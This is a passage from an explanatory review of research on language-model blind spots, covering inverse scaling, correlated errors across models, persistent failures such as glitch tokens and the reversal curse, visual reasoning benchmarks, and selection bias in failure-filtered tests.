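Most of the 375 cases could be luck. For each case, Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability that two equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. That probability was below 5% in only 133 cases. Even that count overstates the evidence, because they selected the cases using the same answers they then tested. In 10,434 comparisons between equally good models, up to about 500 could pass a 5% test by luck.

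After correction for the number of comparisons, the larger model was significantly worse in only 16 cases and significantly better in 2,478. Such a strict test will miss some real reversals, but the results suggest that clear improvements far outnumber clear losses.

The threshold of 5 questions is also low compared with the noise. Saxena and colleagues reran six of the strongest cases on different hardware, with the same models and questions, and the smaller model's advantage changed by up to 11 questions. In nearly half of the 375 cases, the advantage was only 5 to 7 questions. The smaller model still stayed ahead in every rerun of the six strong cases, including those with the answer options in a different order.

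Thirteen types of question produced a case in at least three of the four families, and the camera task did so in all four. This is hard to explain by luck alone, but InternVL3.5's eight sizes give 28 pairs of models, so each type of question had many chances to produce a case in that family.

The models in a family also differ in more than size. Some sizes of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 use a different network to process images. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 30B models in the table, for example, use 3 billion at a time. Without the mixture-of-experts models, 193 cases remain. Gemma 3 is the cleanest comparison because all three sizes use the same image network. Its accuracy on economics fell by 15.5 percentage points from 4B to 12B and by another 23.9 from 12B to 27B. However, the language model may have been trained differently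 at different sizes.

Few reversals lasted across the full range of sizes. Saxena and colleagues found 9 in 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in the three bigger families. More often, accuracy went up and down as model size increased. On a set of 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's score rose unevenly from 8 correct answers at 1B to 18 at 38B, then fell to 8 at 241B.

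Asking the models to reason step by step removed many of the reversals too. The smaller model's typical advantage fell from 8 questions to 0, and in 101 cases the larger model moved ahead by at least 5. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because the cases were chosen for a large advantage, and such advantages tend to shrink on any second test. Reasoning helped least on tasks that depend on seeing. About 42% of the reversals remained on BLINK, the test of visual perception that includes the missing-piece and camera tasks, compared with 8% on the main set of university-level questions.

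The study can't show that model size caused the remaining reversals. Showing that would require training models of several sizes with the same recipe, and more than one model at each size.

### When longer reasoning makes a model worse

More reasoning can also introduce mistakes. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit such mistakes in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2.

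Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning, but only 85–90% when told to reason at length. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when irrelevant computer code replaced the probabilities. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the irrelevant material, but had trouble when a trivial question looked like a famous puzzle. In one example, the model is told that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and is then asked how many rooms there are. Adding more irrelevant text improved o3's accuracy, apparently because it made the puzzle harder to recognise.

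In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also let models choose how long to reason, then compared the shortest and longest of five answers to each question. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest to 30% on the longest when the prompt contained five irrelevant statements. This doesn't prove that long reasoning caused the mistakes, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy on this task hardly changed.

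Results varied a lot between models. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. It also did little harm on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so the failures that come from more reasoning seem to differ from those that come from more parameters. A developer who adds reasoning to fix one kind of failure may introduce another. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may handle the same questions better.

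### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

A different line of research compares models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

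| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | Actual average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 71 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these connections. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, their rate of agreement was about 13 percentage points higher if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both were average. On Hugging Face, the increase was about 5 points.

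This measure doesn't show whether two models fail on the same questions. If they had only one failure in common and chose the same wrong answer to it, their agreement would be 100%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both:

κ = (o − e)/(1 − e)

where

- κ is the similarity of the two models, with 0 meaning that their mistakes are unrelated and values near 1 meaning that they give nearly identical answers;
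- o is the probability that the two models choose the same answer, averaged over the questions;
- e is the value of o for two models of the same accuracy whose mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1%, so their expected agreement, e, would be about 65%. If they actually give the same answer on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.4.

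Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

The pattern seems to hold for later models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu et al., 2025) tested models on 1,125 questions from about 40 kinds of research task, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements. It compared the best models from four companies (GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). In chemistry and physics, the models did well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations above 0.8 for every pair. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a type of porous crystal. If each model had missed 30% of the questions at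 random, all four would have missed the same question less than 1% of the time.

Song and colleagues also found some new failures. GPT-5 was slightly better overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but clearly worse on eight of the research tasks.

### Why shared mistakes count against relocation

As language models become more accurate, their mistakes coincide more, even when different companies trained the models separately. This suggests that something the models have in common determines many of their failures. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, often failed in different places, as we would expect of separately trained models if chance helps decide where blind spots are.

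Shared mistakes also count against the view that scale removes blind spots. If a small model and a large one fail on the same question, scale has neither removed the failure nor moved it.

But several large models may share a mistake that smaller models didn't make, as seems to have happened with the camera task in several model families. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, so their result can't distinguish a failure that persisted as models grew from one that appeared in every large model at about the same stage. To distinguish them, we need to compare small models with large ones.

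Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, compared the errors that small and large models make on mathematics problems. They used a language model to label the errors by type, then ranked the types by frequency. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rankings for the 1.5B and 72B models had a correlation of 0.79. When they pooled the errors of three small models, the correlation with the 72B model rose to 0.91. The correlation between Qwen and Llama models was only 0.43 to 0.46.

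Wu and colleagues used this similarity to improve the 72B model's scores. They put examples of the small models' mistakes, with criticism, into its prompt. The model then averaged 59.2% over five tests, compared with 56.3% when the prompt contained ordinary worked examples.

This is evidence that large models keep the habits of small ones from the same family, but weaker evidence about which questions they fail. A small model might make a careless algebra error on one problem, and a large model might make the same kind of error on a harder one. The second error would be new in a question-by-question count, even though it is the same type.

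### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

All of this might just reflect the questions. Some are hard for everyone, and some have the wrong answer marked as correct.

The second problem could even produce the trend that Kim and Goel found. Suppose 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. Those questions would make up at most 6% of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 50%, but up to 30% for a model that scores 90%. Two excellent models would both give the correct answer to such a question and be marked as making the same mistake.

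*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same question were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 when the most extreme questions were given less weight. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Answer-key mistakes therefore explain little of the shared error in this study, although they may matter more for highly accurate models.

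Forecasting avoids the problem because the answers come from real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. It was high partly because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that forecast about 50% every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no misconception. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

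Question difficulty is harder to rule out as a reason for the similarity. The measure κ adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, but not for some questions being harder than others. If two models each failed the hardest fifth of a test, they would look similar even if they had nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains much of the trend. Difficulty alone also doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong answer, though a tempting wrong option could. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet very few of the questions were too hard for every model, as 98.4% were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

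Models may also agree because they favour the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which could happen if some models lacked the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain letters, and it depended mainly on one very small model. Little pattern remained after Ali accounted for this preference. With only 24 models, the test could have missed small groups of related questions. Still, shared mistakes may come from scattered difficult questions rather than blind spots.

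If a small model and a large one both fail a question, the failure has persisted, even if they failed because the question is hard. A wrong answer key is a more serious problem than difficulty when judging whether scaling moves blind spots, because it can count correct answers as failures.

### Shared training data

The most common explanation for shared mistakes is that companies train their models on much of the same text from the web. If that text repeats a misconception or leaves out a topic, every model learns the same flaw. Larger models can absorb more of this text, so they may become more alike as they improve. Song and colleagues consider similar data and training objectives a more plausible cause than network design. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that non-transformer models weren't noticeably more varied in their mistakes.

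Some of the shared biases may come from the people who wrote the text the models were trained on. Spiro compared the topics on which models and human forecasters forecast too high or too low. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, but this is based on only five topics and could be due to chance.

Companies also train models on text that other models wrote, which could pass mistakes on directly. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

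None of these studies varied only the training data, so the explanation remains unproven. The evidence on model families is also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues found much more similarity within families than between them, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference. Training two large models on separate halves of the web could show how much of the similarity comes from the data.

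If shared data are the cause, switching to a larger model or another company's model often won't fix a failure. Taking the majority answer from several models may not help either. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that grade other models can also miss mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked these shared mistakes as correct.

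## Which published weaknesses have been repaired, and which have lasted?

Some failures of language models became famous soon after people found them, and tests of later models show which have been fixed. A famous failure that lasts for years is especially informative, because developers have a reason to fix it and have probably tried.

### Counting letters

In 2024, users noticed that GPT-4o often counted two r's in "strawberry". A language model receives this word as one to three tokens instead of ten letters, so to count the r's it must have learned how each token is spelled. A larger model may have learned more spellings, but it still doesn't receive the individual letters.

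Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, can count the letters in a word by writing it out one letter at a time, and models that can run code can count them with a one-line program. These two abilities probably account for most of the improvement since then. Familiarity may account for some of it, since web pages about the "strawberry" mistake also give the right answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users caught it counting three b's in "blueberry", so a model could get "strawberry" right and still miscount a similar word.

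### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model rarely saw in training. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described glitch tokens in early 2023. When they asked GPT-3 to repeat the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". People find this task very easy, even with a word they have never seen before.

The trouble starts when developers build the vocabulary, before they train the model:

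1. They begin with an entry for each basic character.
2. They search a large sample of text for the two entries that most often occur side by side, and add the combination as a new entry.
3. They repeat this until the vocabulary is as large as they want. GPT-3's had 50,257 entries.

Common words become single entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary, and so does any odd string that appears often enough in the text used to build it. One such string, "SolidGoldMagikarp", was the name of a Reddit user who posted constantly in a forum where people count upwards together.

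The model then has to learn how to use each entry. Each one has an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random. Training gives the embedding useful values mainly when the entry appears in the text. If the training text leaves out the counting forum, the embedding of "SolidGoldMagikarp" stays almost meaningless, and the rest of the network never learns to respond to it. A larger network trained on the same text would have the same gap.

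A new vocabulary removes old glitch tokens but can bring new ones. GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 entries had none for SolidGoldMagikarp, so the model received the name as several ordinary pieces. But it had an entry for "useRalativeImagePath", a misspelled name from computer code, which became a new glitch token. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched many openly available models for entries with suspicious embeddings, then tested whether the models could repeat them. They found glitch tokens across these models, typically making up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-4o's vocabulary, also from 2024, has about 200,000 entries, including long Chinese phrases from spam and pornographic websites. The model misread some of these phrases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 use a version of the same vocabulary.

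Of the famous weaknesses, glitch tokens come closest to moving elsewhere instead of disappearing, though they move when developers change the vocabulary, not when they scale the model. Developers can prevent them by building the vocabulary from the text they will train on, or by dropping entries that rarely appear in that text. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 doesn't show how many glitch tokens the models of late 2026 have. Outsiders can't inspect the embeddings of most commercial models, so they have to find glitch tokens by trying them.

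### Facts that work in one direction

Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. They called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

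Celebrities' parents appear far more often in text about their children than in text about themselves, which could explain some of the difference. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on facts about invented people. Accuracy on the reversed questions was close to zero, and larger models, with up to 175 billion parameters, did no better than small ones.

Next-token prediction probably explains this. A model trained on the sentence about Cruise's mother learns to predict "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise", but the sentence gives it no training in the reverse. Wang and colleagues' small networks had a similar gap. They had stored the withheld facts but couldn't use them in the second step of an argument.

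Changing the training method can narrow the gap between how well models recall text forward and backward. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues released LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. They tested it against GPT-4o on famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o gave the next line about 83% of the time and the previous line about 34% of the time. LLaDA did about equally well in both directions, worse than GPT-4o on next lines but better on previous ones. Other researchers have reduced the gap by adding reversed text to the training data.

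A model with a search tool can often avoid the problem. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so a model that looks up Pfeiffer and reads about her son will answer correctly. Searching doesn't fix the gap in the model's own memory, which an ordinary next-token model probably still has for any fact that its training text states in only one direction.

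### Altered sums and irrelevant sentences

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school maths problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. Every model did worse when the numbers changed, though the method of solving the problem stayed the same. Adding a single irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more, by about 65% for the worst-affected model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

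Both weaknesses have shrunk but not disappeared. In 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues still found some failures in a small OpenAI model when only the names and numbers changed, and in 2025 irrelevant sentences still caused inverse scaling in Claude Opus 4. Step-by-step reasoning and heavy training on mathematics probably explain the improvement, but developers introduced them together and in larger models, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

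### Errors a model doesn't notice

Language models often continue from their own mistakes without correcting them. They may not know the right answer, or they may know it but not check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, a user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the answer 3 appears as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

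Tsui measured the blind spot as

B = 1 − P_own/P_user

where

- B is the size of the blind spot, with 1 meaning that it is complete;
- P_own is the share of problems the model gets right when the error appears in its own answer;
- P_user is the share it gets right when the same error comes from the user.

Tsui measured a model's blind spot as the proportion by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning and was similar in small and large models. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and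 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The cause seems to be the examples that developers use to teach a model to answer questions. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "wait" and "however". In ordinary collections of examples, the median answer contained none, because people who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 of these words.

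Training on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced it by 89%, so the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves. Reasoning models often produce words like this, and their improvement probably comes more from training on error correction than from size.

The 64.5% figure overstates the problem in normal use, because Tsui planted errors that the models might never have made. In a second test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have been unable to recognise most of the rest, wherever those errors appeared.

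### Simple images

In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models simple visual questions, such as whether two circles overlap and how many times two lines cross. The models averaged under 60% on questions people almost never get wrong. Scores have risen a great deal since then, but simple vision is still the weakest area in tests from late 2026.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind released in November. It has 544 elementary prompts, some with images. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

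Visual errors account for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) cites the technical report's finding that 31% of wrong answers misjudge a position, direction or path and 23% miscount objects. The test has more prompts with images (316) than without (228), but the average image prompt still produced about twice as many wrong answers as the average text prompt, or somewhat more if some errors on images weren't visual.

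Reasoning for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. This fits McDonald and colleagues' suspicion that a model can't correct its misreading of a picture by reasoning. Inspecting an image more doesn't reliably help either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images, which they could inspect with tools and code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, though Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often.

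### Right every time

Kelly and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model gets an easy question right every time. They arranged the prompts in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. They then tested 18 models and scored them in several ways:

- Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are right.
- Family pass@4 credits a model for succeeding at least once in four attempts.
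- Family pass^4 credits a model only if it gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers in a row.

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt, and its errors are independent. It will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts, since the chance of four failures is 0.03^4, or less than one in a million. The chance that it succeeds every time is 0.97^4, or 89%, over four attempts and 0.97^16, or 61%, over 16.

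The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, well below their single-attempt accuracy of about 97%. Unrelated slips would have lowered the average further, to about 61%, so their slips must be related. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right and completed 92.4% of the families. It would have completed only about 70% if its slips were unrelated, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families, as we would expect if it has blind spots and not just occasional lapses.

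These blind spots are only partial, though. The leading models could solve every family some of the time, so taking the most common of several answers would probably fix many of the failures. Generating several answers is practical for a single question but less so for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

Models differ much more in reliability than their accuracy on single attempts suggests. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7% of families and the weakest of the 18 models completed 18.6%, although every model in the comparison that Kelly and colleagues charted scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern on scientific images, where models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered correctly on all three attempts in 103 of the 161 tasks.

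People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people answered each original question in the First Exam, and Faisal reports that they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top five models. Nobody asked them to answer each question 16 times, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%. People may misread a prompt once and then get it right, or they may make the same mistake each time.

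### What a scene implies

People score far higher than AI models on another new visual test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and the start-up Elorian, presents 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't directly show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stopped running after a bus. Models had to answer in their own words and meet every point of a marking scheme. Twenty people scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs has since added Gemini 4 Argon to its ranking, at 55.4%.

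Some of the failures are entirely consistent. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered from right to left on all three attempts. Elorian chose its six sample questions to illustrate this consistency, and the three models gave the same wrong answer to each one. In the full test, when five or more models failed a question, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Voting among attempts or models wouldn't help with failures like these.

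Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 model failures by cause. About 53% came from misperceiving something visible, such as which way an object faces, and 41% from guessing wrong about something hidden. Only 5% came from faulty logic. Having the models reason more and use image tools brought modest gains.

Newer models do much better, however:

| Product line | Oldest version tested | Newest version tested |
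| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 23.5% (version 4.8) | 44.6% (5.5) |
| GPT Sol | 30.0% (5.6) | 46.6% (6.1) |
| Gemini Flash | 32.6% (3.5) | 41.6% (3.8) |
| Muse Spark | 24.5% (1.2) | 37.4% (1.3) |
| GPT Luna | 21.6% (5.6) | 21.0% (6) |

At that pace the gap between models and people could close within a few more versions, as other gaps have. It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from scale, because companies rarely publish the sizes of these models. Comparing a company's cheaper and more expensive models gives a rough idea, since the cheaper ones are probably smaller. In OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Astra scored 53.6%, Sol 31.2% and Luna 21.0%. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored only two points more than the Flash version, which is within the margin of error, and Xiaomi's MiMo 2.6 Pro and Flash were level.

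### Tests that keep only failures

Many tests of AI weaknesses contain only questions that some model has already got wrong. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions. Its makers rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) points out that this filtering explains the very low first scores, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. A test built this way will find failures however good the models are, as long as they fail on something.

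The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail 5% of a pool of 10,000 questions, and their failures are unrelated:

| | First model right | First model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second model right | 9,025 | 475 |
| Second model wrong | 475 | 25 |

If someone builds a test from the 500 questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 95%, although neither is better. If the second model is newer, this looks like a large improvement. A test built from the second model's failures would give the opposite result.

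Replacing the first model with the second removes 475 failures, leaves 25 in place and introduces 475 new ones. The test includes all the removed and persisting failures but none of the new ones, because the filter excluded every question the first model got right. A test filtered on old models can therefore show that a blind spot has closed or lasted, but not that it has moved.

A model can even seem to improve without having changed. If it fails each question at random one time in 20, and someone retests it on only the questions it failed, it will score about 95%.

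Some of the later rise in scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* is probably of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. Any new model whose mistakes differed from those of the filtering models would have gained some points, even if it was no better overall. The worked example exaggerates the effect, since real models share many of their mistakes. The rapid progress on FrontierMath also suggests that much of the gain is real.

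### How much of the evidence survives

The First Exam filtered its questions too. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a person. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail on simple questions in general.

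But the filter was lenient. A question that every model fails only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one wrong answer in 20, so the test probably includes many questions that the old models usually got right. The newest models weren't among the five used for filtering, so when GPT-6.2 Astra fails a question that a model from the spring also failed, the filter can't have created that failure, which has either lasted or come back.

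Rankings of companies are less reliable. Two of the five filtering models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models tend to inherit their predecessors' mistakes, the filter will have selected more questions that Gemini and Claude models get wrong than questions that GPT models get wrong. This may have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra's lead, though nobody has measured how much.

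The filter also raises human scores. Faisal reports that an original question stayed in the test only if at least three of the four human raters answered it correctly, so their average was unlikely to be low. The Sixth Sense questions had to pass three reviewers, who dropped any that people might disagree about, and only 522 of 3,466 remained. People would probably score below 93.1% on questions not selected for human agreement.

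The models' scores on the Sixth Sense questions are less biased by selection, because the reviewers mainly checked that people agreed on an answer, not that models got it wrong. They also rejected questions that a sharper close-up of the picture would answer, which may have removed some that models could easily answer. Neither rule favours new models over old ones, so the improvement from one version to the next should be real.

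Selection matters least when researchers generate the test by a rule, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with their templates. It also matters little in Tsui's experiment, which compares the same error in two positions, and in the search for glitch tokens, because researchers can check every entry in a vocabulary. To find new failures, researchers need questions that weren't filtered using an older model's answers. Saxena and colleagues' comparison of small and large vision-language models used standard tests, so it could count losses as well as gains.

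The First Exam's makers plan to renew it with questions that today's models get wrong, and a public competition to collect them runs until December 15, 2026. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions. That will keep the test difficult, but it means scores could stay the same from one edition to the next even as models improve. To track progress, the makers would have to keep running new models on the old questions, including the ones their first filter rejected.
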